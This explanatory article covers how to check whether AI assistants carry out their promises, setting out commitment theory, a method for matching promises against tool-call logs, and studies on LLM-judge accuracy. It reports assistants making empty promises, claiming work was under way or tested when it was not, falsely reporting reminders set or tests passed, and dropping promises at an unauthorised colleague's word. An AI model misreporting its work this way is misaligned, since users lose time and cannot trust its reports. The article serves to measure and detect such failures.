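# Do AI assistants carry out the actions they promise? Evidence on kept and unkept promises

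## What counts as a promise by an AI assistant, and when has it been kept?

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language and does work for them, such as editing files, searching documents or setting reminders. It is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot change a file by itself, so it writes a structured request, called a tool call. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The scaffold also keeps the records and controls when the model runs again.

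A turn is everything the assistant does, including tool calls, between receiving a user message and handing control back. In a coding task, a single turn can include many edits and tests. A session is one continuous conversation or working period, and the transcript records all its messages, tool calls and tool results. The tool-call log is the part of the transcript that the scaffold, not the model, writes as the calls happen.

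The model does not run between turns, so it cannot wait for nine o'clock or watch for a test to finish. An ordinary chat scaffold starts the model only when the user sends a message. If the scaffold includes a scheduler, the assistant can use it to run again in the morning. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Empty Commitments*, a study of promises that assistants cannot keep, that developers describe the model's tools to it but almost never tell it whether it will run again.

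### Promises and the statements that resemble them

A promise is a statement by the assistant that it will perform a particular action. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to refactor a billing program (reorganise its code without changing what it does). Partway through, the assistant notices that the date parser, which converts typed dates into a standard form, misreads dates written with the day first. It writes, "I'll fix the date parser after the refactor." This is a deferred promise, because the assistant will do other work before the promised action.

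Several kinds of sentences are easily mistaken for promises. "Want me to fix the date parser?" is an offer, which commits the assistant to nothing unless the user says yes. "I can fix date parsers" states an ability. "Let me open the date parser", followed immediately by the tool call that opens the file, describes the next step. "I've fixed the date parser" is a completion report, a claim about the past that is already true or false.

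Tang and colleagues sort statements in much the same way, but they count anything the assistant announces and does within one turn as narration rather than a promise. That suits their question, which is whether the assistant will ever run again to do what it said. Their definition of a promise is too narrow for coding work, where an assistant may say it will get to the parser "after the refactor" and finish the refactor long before the turn ends. It can forget the parser within a long turn just as it can between turns, so a statement that puts other work before the action should count as a promise.

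The wording alone does not determine whether an assistant has made a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" and promises nothing. Similarly, an assistant that drafts a cover letter containing "I will follow up next week" has not promised to follow up, because the letter speaks for the applicant. Automatic detectors have trouble with this distinction. When Tang and colleagues ran theirs over chat logs from 2023 and 2024, a human check of 49 apparent empty promises confirmed only 7. Most of the flagged passages were lines in stories, emails or role-play that the user had asked for, or the assistant describing the reply it was writing. People do better with a written guide. Two annotators working independently on replies from the main experiment agreed almost perfectly on how to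 label the outcome (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance).

Polite phrases are harder to classify. Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, reports the linguist Inge Egner's finding that in some West African cultures "I will come to the ceremony" can be a polite phrase that neither side treats as binding. Assistants use stock polite phrases too. Tang and colleagues don't count "I'm here if you need me" as a promise, but they do count "I'll keep this in mind for our future conversations". That seems right, because a user who has just mentioned a shellfish allergy may well rely on it.

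### Who owes what to whom

Well before today's language-model assistants, computer scientists developed an account of commitments for systems in which programs from different makers interact but cannot inspect each other's workings. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x commits to the creditor y that the condition p will come about, within a group G whose conventions apply to both. In the example, the assistant is the debtor, the programmer is the creditor, the group is the software project with its standards for what counts as a fix, and p is "the date parser reads day-first dates correctly".

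Singh insists that p be judged by the state of the world, not by what anyone believes. Committing to make the sky green differs from committing to make it appear green to the creditor, just as repairing a parser differs from making it look repaired, and each commitment calls for different evidence. Singh also points out that a debtor can create a commitment just by speaking but usually cannot discharge one that way, so saying "I've fixed it" does not keep the promise to fix it.

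Singh leaves time out for simplicity, but *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) includes it. In that paper, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a content and, where needed, a condition, and it passes through a series of states. The date-parser promise starts as conditional and becomes active when the refactor ends. It is then fulfilled if the assistant makes the fix within the time allowed, or violated if it doesn't. If the assistant instead promises to keep the tests passing throughout the refactor, a single failure violates the promise, and it counts as fulfilled only once the refactor has ended without one.

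In their scheme, a commitment that has been fulfilled stays fulfilled. A programmer would hardly agree if the assistant repaired the parser and undid the repair ten minutes later. This is a reason to check the code at the end of the period as well as right after the edit.

Fornara and Colombetti also explain how a bare "Sure" can be a promise. A request creates what they call a precommitment, and the hearer turns it into a commitment by accepting. The promised action and its object then come from the user's message.

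The two accounts disagree about who may cancel a commitment. Singh allows the debtor to cancel, subject to the group's policies, and distinguishes this from release by the creditor or the group, which counts as neither success nor failure. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel. The difference matters if the assistant writes "I'm leaving the date parser as it is" and stops. If that were enough to cancel the promise, an assistant could avoid ever being counted as breaking one by withdrawing each promise it was about to break. The stricter rule is better for measurement. A later essay by Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives a similar rule for business protocols, under which a party complies only if it discharges every commitment whose condition has come true, and cancelling does not count. An open withdrawal still serves the programmer better than silence, so it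 should be noted beside the verdict.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses Promise Theory, in which a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody. On that view, the assistant never owed the programmer a fix. Whether the fix took place is a factual question that does not depend on this view. The word "debtor" does not imply moral duties either, since Singh says commitments differ from obligations partly in having no moral connotation.

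### Whether the assistant could do it

Singh's definition allows a debtor to commit to the impossible, such as turning the sky green. Explaining what is wrong with such a promise requires an idea from the philosophy of language. *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) sets out conditions for a sincere promise free of defects. The promise must be about a future act by the speaker. The hearer must want it done, and it must not be obvious that it would happen anyway. The speaker must intend to do it and intend the words to create an obligation.

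This list has no separate condition for ability, because Searle reasons that anyone who intends to do something thinks it possible. The intention guarantees only that belief, and Mendoza objects in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that a speaker can be sincere about something that cannot be done. Tang and colleagues cite Searle's later work for a stronger requirement, that the speaker can actually perform the act, and they test it against the assistant's tools and scaffold. This requirement is more useful for assistants, because a model that nobody has told about its scaffold has little basis for a belief about whether it will be running tomorrow.

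An empty promise is one that the assistant's tools and scaffold could not carry out when the assistant made it. Tang and colleagues find three ways this can happen. There may be no tool for the action, as when an assistant without email says "I'll email you the summary". The action may be due when the assistant is not running and has no scheduler. Or someone else may have to act, and the assistant has no way to delegate, as when it says "A colleague will call you back". Searle had already observed that people cannot promise what someone else will do, though they can promise to see that the person does it. A tool that files a ticket with a support team gives the assistant a way to do that.

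An unanchored promise is one that the assistant could keep but for which it has not made the necessary tool call. For example, an assistant with a reminder tool says "I'll remind you at 9 am" but doesn't create the reminder. A promise is broken if the assistant could have kept it but did not act when the occasion came. Readers can tell whether a promise is empty or unanchored from the turn in which it appears, but they can only tell later whether it was broken. The assistant can still keep an unanchored promise if, in this example, the user happens to write again before 9 am and the assistant then sets the reminder.

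### Checkable promises and their verdicts

Checking a promise requires identifying its action, its object and when it falls due. The date-parser promise has all three, but the action and the timing are ambiguous. "Fix" could mean editing the function or making it work, and the programmer surely wants the second. "After the refactor" gives a start time but no deadline. Without a deadline, the promise can never count as broken, because the assistant might always do it later. A sensible deadline is when the assistant declares the whole job finished, or at the latest when the session ends.

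A promise can specify a result without specifying the method. In Singh's example, a merchant who commits to supplying a cello string may take it from any rack in the shop. Similarly, an assistant that promises to fix a parser may rewrite it or use a library. But if the assistant says "I'll write a failing test first and then fix the parser", the order is part of the promise, and fixing the parser without writing the test first does not keep it.

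"I'll be more careful" gives a checker almost nothing to verify because it names no action, object or deadline. Later mistakes or successes don't show whether the assistant kept the promise, since careful workers still make mistakes and the next tasks may have been easy. "I'll run the tests before every commit" could express the same intention, and a checker could use the tool-call log to see whether the assistant did so.

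For a promise that passes this test, or that fails it in some identifiable way, seven verdicts are possible.

| Verdict | How the date-parser promise would earn it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The refactor ended, and the assistant then changed the parser so that it reads day-first dates correctly. |
| Partly kept | The assistant changed the parser, which now reads day-first dates with slashes but still misreads those with dots. |
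| Broken | The refactor ended and the assistant was able to edit the parser, but it declared the job finished without doing so. |
| Empty | The assistant could read the code but had no tool for changing it. |
| Released or replaced by the user | The programmer wrote "leave the parser alone", or asked for a new date library in its place. |
| Not yet due | The refactor is still under way. |
| Impossible to tell | The transcript breaks off soon after the refactor, with no sign of what the assistant did next. |

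Fornara and Colombetti's scheme has no counterpart to "partly kept" because the content of a commitment comes out either true or false. "Partly kept" makes sense only where a promise has parts that a checker can judge one by one, and people who divide the promise differently will reach different answers. Fornara and Colombetti do have a state called "empty", but they use the word for a commitment whose condition failed, as would happen if the programmer dropped the refactor. The assistant could have kept that promise, but it never fell due.

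### An unkept promise and a lie

None of these verdicts implies that the assistant lied. Lying depends on what a speaker intended or believed when speaking, and an assistant can fail to fix the parser because a tool failed or because the promise was no longer in the text the model was working from. Conversely, a person who promises with no intention of following through may change their mind and do it. Searle holds that an insincere promise is still a promise, since the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention whether or not they have it.

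Ogleznev disagrees, arguing that there is no promise without the intention. By that test, counting an assistant's promises would require establishing what a language model intends, which a transcript does not record. The commitment account avoids this problem by treating commitments as public and goals as private. Singh illustrates the difference with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It may have good evidence that no more than 100 will turn up, and Singh does not regard the practice as deception. But if 105 arrive, the airline still breaks its commitment to five of them.

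## How can a promise be checked against the transcript?

A promise made in a coding session can be checked by comparing it with the later entries in the tool-call log. The assistant writes its promises and closing summary, but the scaffold writes the log as the calls happen, so the log is independent of the assistant's own account. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such records from 5,851 developer sessions with both what assistants said they would do and what they said they had done.

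### Six steps from a promise to a verdict

The checker first copies the promise word for word and notes the number of the turn in which the assistant made it. The turn number matters because only later actions can keep the promise. For example, an edit the assistant made to the date parser in turn 1 does not count towards a promise it made in turn 2.

Next, before looking at what the assistant did, the checker writes down the promised action, its object and when it is due. Someone who has already seen the assistant edit the parser will be tempted to read a promise to "fix" it as a promise to "edit" it. A sentence that promises two things, such as "I'll fix the parser and update the documentation", becomes two entries.

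The third step is to look for a release by the user. With a single programmer, this means reading the later messages for "leave the parser alone" or something similar. Releases are harder to check in shared channels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, put an assistant in a simulated company chat, where it promises one employee to book a room or send a report once some condition holds. They vary who calls off the promise. Under their rule, which extends Singh's, the person who received the promise can release the assistant, and so can anyone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy. A manager's rank alone is not enough. If a colleague reports that Alice no longer needs the room, that is only evidence that Alice may have released the assistant, so the checker should look for a message from Alice herself.

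A checker that ignores whether the person cancelling a promise had the authority to do so would record some broken promises as released. When a colleague with no authority directly told OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to drop a promise, and the operator had set no policy on cancellations, the model dropped it in 83% of runs, and those promises count as broken.

The checker then searches the log, from the due point onwards, for a matching action. Wei and colleagues use a fixed rule that counts a promise as carried out if the assistant called the promised tool with the promised arguments after the condition held. They score earlier calls separately. The rule works because each promise in their simulation corresponds to one particular tool call. A promise such as "Fix the date parser" has no single matching call, because the assistant could do it in several ways.

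Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had the same difficulty matching statements from final reports to the log, so they used rules first and a language model for the remaining statements. If a statement names a file or command, their program finds the first log entry that contains the name. If a statement says the assistant left a file alone, the program accepts it if no entry touches that file. The rules settled 45.2% of the statements and the model 52.8%. To check promises, their program would have to start searching at the promise instead of at the top of the log.

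The fifth step is to read what each matching call returned, because a log includes requests that failed. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding sessions and found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes the assistant requested (1.1%) never succeeded. A checker that counted requests would have marked all 40 as done.

If the assistant promised tests, the checker needs to find a test run that passed after the last edit. Evidence from an earlier version of the code may not hold for the version delivered, as *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants in interactive sessions, points out. A command can also name a test file without running any tests. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, the assistant reported that all tests passed, but the log held only text searches through the test files.

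The sixth step is to choose one of the seven verdicts, from "kept" to "impossible to tell".

### The date parser, worked through

The transcript below is invented.

| Entry | What the transcript records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The programmer asks for a refactor of the billing program. |
| 2 | Turn 1 begins. The assistant opens the billing code and the date parser. |
| 3 | The assistant notes that the parser misreads day-first dates and writes, "I'll fix the date parser after the refactor." |
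| 4 | The assistant edits the billing code three times. All three edits succeed. |
| 5 | The assistant runs the test suite. All 42 tests pass. |
| 6 | The assistant asks what to call one of the new functions and hands back control. |
| 7 | The programmer supplies a name and does not mention the parser. |
| 8 | Turn 2 begins. The assistant renames the function, which completes the refactor. |
| 9 | The assistant edits the date parser. The edit succeeds. |
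| 10 | The assistant writes that everything is done, and the session ends. |

The assistant made the promise in turn 1, and it was due after entry 8. The programmer could have withdrawn it at entry 7 but did not. Entry 9 is the only action that matches the promise.

The assistant promised to fix the parser after the refactor, which means making it read day-first dates correctly. Entry 9 shows that it edited the parser, which would be enough if it had promised only an edit, but nobody ran the new code. The verdict from the transcript alone is therefore "impossible to tell". A checker who still has the code can reach a firmer verdict by testing the parser on 31/12/2026 and other day-first dates.

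Suppose the assistant had instead written, "I'll fix the date parser after the refactor and run the tests." The log would then be enough to show that it broke the second half of its promise, because it ran the tests only once, before editing the parser, and then declared the job finished. The promise was at best partly kept, even if the new parser works.

Even a passing test run after entry 9 would not have shown that the parser worked. The same 42 tests passed at entry 5, when the parser was still misreading dates, so evidently none of them includes a day-first date. Such gaps are common. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of unsupervised coding agents, found that 59% of the submissions that fell short had followed a clean local test run. To find out whether a promised fix works, the checker has to test for the specific fault.

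### How well software finds promises and test runs

People can check a handful of transcripts by hand, but checking thousands requires software. Software works best for steps that involve only reading commands and their output. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* uses fixed text-matching rules, with no language model, to determine whether an agent ran tests and whether the last run passed. In a check on 20 requests, the rules matched all 100 labels for what the agent did and 18 of 20 for the outcome of the last run. The rules still leave some room for choice. Under the original version, 61.3% of the sampled requests ended with a passing run followed by a claim of success, compared with 56.3% under an independent rewrite.

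Finding the promises is harder. Researchers usually grade this kind of extraction by precision, the share of extracted items that really are in the text, and recall, the share of items in the text that the software extracted. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model list the actions that assistants said they intended to take, and then checked 50 passages by hand. Of the 171 actions listed, 33 were not in the text, which gives a precision of 0.807. The model listed every clearly stated intention in 41 of the 50 passages (0.820). They report an F1 of 0.814, above the threshold of 0.75 they had set beforehand. The 0.820 is cruder than ordinary recall because a passage with one missed intention counts the same as a passage with five.

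The 33 false items tended to come from two kinds of text. In some, the assistant had described a fix and the model mistook the description for a next step. In others, the assistant was explaining a plan without proposing to carry it out. These mistakes are especially harmful when checking promises, because the assistant has no reason to perform an action it never promised, so the checker records a broken promise that did not exist. They also affect any estimate of how many announced steps assistants abandon. The detector in Tang and colleagues' single-turn checker for empty promises did less well, with an F1 of 0.67 against human labels.

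Some scaffolds give the assistant a to-do list tool, which records planned steps in a fixed format, so they don't have to be extracted from prose. These lists are not enough on their own, because they often differ from the plans that assistants write in prose. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two in the same 535 sessions, the average F1 was only 0.275. Assistants tended to write the lists early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plans later, after reading the code. If an assistant found a fault in the date parser in the middle of a refactor and promised to fix it, that promise could easily be missing from the list.

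### How well a language model judges the outcome

The weakest automated step was deciding whether the log supported a statement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took 99 claims about completed work that their rules could not match and that a language model had judged. They judged each claim by hand without seeing the model's answer. These claims came from final reports, not promises, but checking a promise also requires deciding whether the log contains an action that does what the words describe.

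| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model and the hand coding agree on 55 claims, or 56%. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 45% of the time, so the 56% figure overstates how well the two match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. Here that is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or 0.185.

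Most of the disagreements favored the assistant. The model wrongly marked 37 claims as supported and only 7 as unsupported, so it counted 33 unsupported claims where the hand coding found 63. A judge that errs this way would pass many unkept promises as kept. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's rate of unsupported claims. The model should do better over all claims, because these 99 were the hard ones left after the rules had dealt with the easy ones.

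Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automated check that failed for another reason. Their company runs an assistant that takes food and drink orders, and a language model grades its conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in one batch of 100 conversations, and the automatic quality gate had flagged none of them. Many of the defects involved several turns, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an earlier order.

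The model had detected some of this, and it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its grading form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so almost every note about a confirmation or a shopping cart went under brand voice, and the gate did not use those scores. The numbers come from one company's product, but the lesson applies to others. A general request to grade a session is unlikely to catch an unkept promise, so the form should name the promise, when it is due and the action to look for.

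### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

An imperfect judge can still give a usable estimate of the overall rate of kept promises if someone has measured its mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are estimated from a sample that people have labelled. Here, sensitivity is the share of kept promises that the judge labels kept, and specificity is the share of unkept promises that it labels unkept.

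The judge's "kept" pile contains most of the promises that really were kept, plus some unkept ones that it let through. If p is the share of all promises in that pile, then

p = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In an invented example, a judge labels 650 of 1,000 promises as kept. On 200 other promises that people have labelled by hand, the judge correctly labels 90 of the 100 kept ones (a sensitivity of 0.90) but only 60 of the 100 unkept ones (a specificity of 0.60). Corrected for these errors, the share of promises kept is (0.65 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 50%. As a check, if 500 of the 1,000 promises were kept, the judge would label 450 of them as kept, plus 200 of the 500 unkept ones, for a total of 650.

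The correction makes the estimate less precise. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for uncertainty in both the 200 hand labels and the 1,000 promises, and in this example it runs from about 37% to 63%. More hand labels would narrow it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a poor judge. If the invented judge had a specificity of 0.20, the denominator would be 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in p would move the answer by ten points. The judge in the 99-claim comparison comes close to this. Its sensitivity of 29/36 and specificity of 26/63 give a denominator of about 0.22. Those figures may not hold for the full set of claims, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich chose the sample to cover each of the model's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also point out that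 if a gate flags nothing, the formula has no signal from which to recover the true rate.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of item. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, using a judge that scored well (61 of 70 and 91 of 94). The hand-labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls it plausible but untested that the error rates carry over to such pairs. The assumption is riskier for promises, because a judge that rarely errs on "I'll run the tests" may often err on "I'll fix the parser". Each kind of promise should therefore have its own hand-labelled sample.

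### Promises that the transcript leaves undecided

Even a perfect judge cannot find what the transcript does not contain. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the study of empty promises, gives some idea of how often this matters. The researchers had a language model read 20,574 coding sessions and extract episodes in which an assistant departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. The first pass produced 29,896 episodes. A manual check of 100 found recurring mistakes, so the researchers added a second pass to check whether the evidence supported each episode. It kept 16,118, or 53.9%.

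The reasons for rejecting the others also apply to checking promises. In 35.68% of the rejected episodes, the assistant may have carried out the supposedly missing action outside the recorded chat. A further 12.96% came from sessions that ended before the assistant could finish, and 8.70% depended on project facts that the evidence did not show. In 0.38%, the model had misread the markers that the researchers' software left where it shortened the transcript. In most of the rest, the developer had never objected to the criticised conduct.

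The second pass seems to have worked. Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% genuine. Much of the benefit came from giving the model a list of the kinds of missing evidence that prove nothing. When the researchers removed the list, the model accepted far more episodes, and 27 of the 30 new ones they checked were wrong. A promise checker could use a similar list before marking a promise as broken. But it could not use the surviving episodes as a count of broken promises, because they leave out promises that lapsed without the developer complaining.

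The same problem arises when a session ends before the refactor is finished, or just after, when the assistant may have been about to start on the parser. The end of the session can serve as a deadline only if the promise was due and the assistant handed back control without acting on it.

Even then, the fix may come in another session. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions, typically 8.8 days apart, in which the later session used files from the earlier one. A single session can also be too long for the tools used to read it. Of the 45 sessions, 19 lasted more than a day, and a viewer limited to two megabytes of history would not show 48.1% of all the transcript data. A checker who sees only part of the history may miss either the promise or the action.

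How the checker treats undecided promises can change the result more than the assistant's behaviour does. In another invented case, an assistant made 100 promises that it was able to keep. It kept 48 and broke 12, the user released it from 10, and 30 are undecided.

| How the rate is worked out | Result |
|---|---|
| Kept, out of the 60 that fell due and that the checker could decide | 80% |
| Kept, out of the 90 not released, with every undecided promise counted as broken | 53% |
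| Kept, out of the same 90, with every undecided promise counted as kept | 87% |
| Kept, out of all 100 | 48% |

The first row is the follow-through rate, the share of promises carried out among those that fell due and can be checked. It is the natural headline figure, but it tends to overstate how often the assistant keeps its promises. A promise counts as kept as soon as the action appears in the log but as broken only after the deadline has passed, so a transcript that ends early loses more broken promises than kept ones. Publishing the 53% and the 87% alongside the 80% shows readers how much the result depends on the missing records. The last row is hard to defend because it penalizes the assistant when the user changes their mind.

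A run that was cut short sometimes does belong in the denominator. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with faults in the working environment, some of which only outside help could fix, and stopped any run that reached 80 steps. About a third of the runs that needed outside help used all 80 steps, and the researchers counted these as failures to stop. This is fair because 98.5% of the runs with no fault, or with a fault that cleared on a retry, finished within the limit. A promise that falls due early in such a run and is still unkept at the limit could reasonably count as broken. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a recording stops for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

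### The same method applied to people

Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, used much the same method to audit written promises by researchers. When reviewers criticise a paper submitted to a conference, the authors reply, often promising new experiments or clearer explanations in the final version. Usually nobody checks whether they made the changes. Chen and Gurevych had one language model copy promises word for word from the replies and another look for each promised change in the final paper.

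| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Promises extracted | 84,739 | 4,320 |
| Average per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Fulfilled | 75.89% | 72.91% |

About a quarter of the promises at these two conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and EMNLP (language technology), therefore went unfulfilled. Missing experiments and comparisons were the largest group, at 28% of unfulfilled promises for ICLR and 32% for EMNLP. These promises are easier to check than those in coding sessions in one way, because they are all due by the final version of the paper.

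The instructions for extracting promises give "We have added …" as an example, but this is a completion report by the definitions used for assistants. Authors who write that have usually made the change already, so counting such statements as promises probably raises the fulfilment rate. The verdict is also only yes or no, and Chen and Gurevych acknowledge that this misrepresents authors who ran two of three promised experiments.

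The accuracy of the verdicts is a bigger worry. On a sample of 600 promises, three language models scored between 74% and 78%, and human evaluators scored 72.86% on a similar measure. If about one verdict in four is wrong, there may be as many wrong verdicts as unfulfilled promises. The correction requires knowing how often promises were wrongly passed and how often they were wrongly failed, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. The estimate that about a quarter of promises go unfulfilled is therefore rough, and it is an unreliable standard for how well assistants should do.

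Chen and Gurevych also caution against treating an unfulfilled promise as a sign of bad faith. Authors may have run an experiment, found nothing of interest and left it out. The final paper looks the same whether they did that or never ran the experiment. An assistant's tool-call log would usually show whether it carried out the promised action.

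## Could the assistant have done what it promised?

An empty promise is impossible to keep from the start, so researchers can measure how often assistants make one without waiting to see what happens later. Researchers need only the reply and a list of what the assistant could do.

### Promises of work between messages

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, have complained about such promises for years. TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long manual task like this* describes a journalist's attempt to have ChatGPT transcribe a long document into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote that "Stage 1 is in progress", and said only after several failed attempts that it could not work between turns. The journalist eventually had it transcribe one page at a time.

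Posts on OpenAI's community forum describe similar cases. In *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a subscriber recalls asking GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, to build something. Four weeks later it reported that it had finished and tested the work, but the subscriber learned from a support service that it could do neither. In *Lying and false promises day after day*, a user was waiting for an audio transcription that was always due the next day. Another, in *Let me get working on that for you*, gave up after 20 minutes. How much time people lose depends on how soon they notice. A user with memory problems writes in *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does* that it can take weeks to realise that promised work never came.

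These complaints show how the problem can arise, but not how common it is, because they come without transcripts. The users wanted large jobs done, and ChatGPT offered to go away and work on them, as a human contractor might. The subscriber with the four-week project asked several times whether the work was real, and each time ChatGPT said it was.

### An experiment with 293 requests

*Empty Commitments* (Tang et al.) measured how often assistants make promises they cannot keep when a user asks for something to happen later. It used 293 requests: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each to watch for an event, arrange a call from a person, deliver something later, and remember something for the next conversation.

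The assistant answered each request in five setups. In one it had no tools. In another it had basic tools, such as a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets it act later. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to file tickets with a human team. Tang and colleagues tested these abilities separately so they could see what each one changed. The assistant could not send email or make phone calls in any setup.

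They also varied whether the developer's instructions described the runtime, meaning when the assistant runs and what it keeps afterwards. Half the runs had no such description, as is usual in real products. The other half included a few plain facts, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." Finally, the assistant was either a general helper or a customer support agent for a fictional energy company.

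That makes 20 conditions. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered every request once in each condition, giving 23,440 replies. They were Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, produced another 5,860 replies in a separate run.

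A reply failed if it contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise (one the assistant could have kept, but made without the tool call needed to set it up), or a false claim that the assistant had already done something, such as "Reminder set for 9 am" when no reminder had been set. "I can't do that" counted as a good answer only when no tool could do the job. Otherwise it counted as a needless refusal, so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by declining everything.

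### How the checker reaches a verdict

In the checker's first stage, a language model copies out each promise in the reply and notes who is to act, when, and what abilities the promise needs. The model isn't told which tools the assistant had, so this can't influence what it counts as a promise.

Fixed rules then compare what each promise needs with the assistant's setup. For "I'll remind you tomorrow morning", they check whether the assistant had a scheduler and, if so, whether it called the scheduler in the same turn. The rules don't check the contents of the call, so a reminder set for 9 pm would count as keeping a promise to remind the user at 9 am.

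Next, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions about the whole reply, including whether the assistant declines the request and whether it claims to have taken an action that no tool call performed. A short program turns all this into one label.

To test the checker, two people labelled 300 replies by hand, including 100 that both labelled. The checker agreed with their labels 77% of the time (a kappa of 0.70). It caught 92% of the replies they considered failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. Its typical mistake was to label a reply an empty promise when the annotators read it as an honest refusal or a clarifying question.

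### What happened without tools

When the four small models acted as a general helper, with no tools and no information about the runtime, they failed in 45.9% of their replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen to 59.7% for Ministral. The models honestly declined in 41.2% of replies, so they could give the right answer but did so inconsistently.

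Some of those failures are false alarms by the checker. Removing them lowers the rate to 31.5%, which Tang and colleagues treat as a minimum because it doesn't include failures the checker missed. If the checker missed 8% of real failures, as it did in the hand-labelled sample, the true rate would be about 34%.

The share of replies that failed varied greatly with the type of request. The table shows this share for the small models, averaged over the two roles.

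| What the user asked for | No tools, nothing said about the runtime | No tools, runtime stated | Scheduler, nothing said about the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember something for next time | 82% | 56% | 62% |
| Deliver something later | 47% | 18% | 4% |
| A reminder or follow-up | 28% | 11% | 3% |
| A call from a person | 24% | 16% | 14% |
| Watch for an event | 19% | 7% | 6% |

A natural reply to "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish" is "I'll remember." That is true until the conversation ends, because the message stays in the model's input until then.

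The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests, and Tang and colleagues had to write many of them. They built 153 of the 293 from templates, including almost all the memory requests and every request for later delivery. The small models failed on 52% of the templated requests, 26% of those adapted from real voice-assistant commands, and 12% of those from a customer-support collection. The discount for false alarms lowers the voice-command figure to 18%. An assistant that mostly receives requests for reminders would probably do better than the overall rate suggests.

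For the general helper without tools, 54.8% of the promises were empty mainly because the assistant would not be running when it was supposed to act, and 43.9% because it had no way to perform the action. Only 1.3% depended on other people. The customer support agent failed less often overall (30.6%), but in 27.3% of its promises it said that a colleague or team would act. A model playing a company's representative tends to make promises on the company's behalf.

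GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies as a general helper without tools, and it made no false claims in any setup. It usually declined and explained what the user could do instead. However, GPT-6.1 Sol was also the language model inside the checker, so it graded its own replies. Nobody measured how accurately it did this, because all the hand-labelled replies came from the small models. It also ran with different sampling and reasoning settings from theirs. Lenient grading alone is unlikely to explain the wide gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the small models, but the 4.4% is less certain than its statistical interval (2.4% to 6.8%) implies.

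### What changed when the assistant had a tool

For the general helper, the small models' failure rate fell to 32.8% with the basic tools. Adding memory brought it to 28.8%, tickets to 23.7%, and a scheduler to 14.8%. Most of the failures that remained with a scheduler came from requests a scheduler cannot handle. Memory requests alone account for about two thirds of them, based on the figures in the table.

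A promise is unanchored when the assistant has the right tool to carry it out but doesn't call it. With a scheduler, the small models left 16.4% of the promises that needed a tool call unanchored. More than half of these were in replies where the assistant was waiting for information, such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" Without those replies, the rate was 7.6%. It was 8.6% with a memory tool and 2.3% with a ticket tool. GPT-6.1 Sol, with a scheduler, left 1.2% of the promises that needed a tool call unanchored (interval 0% to 4%).

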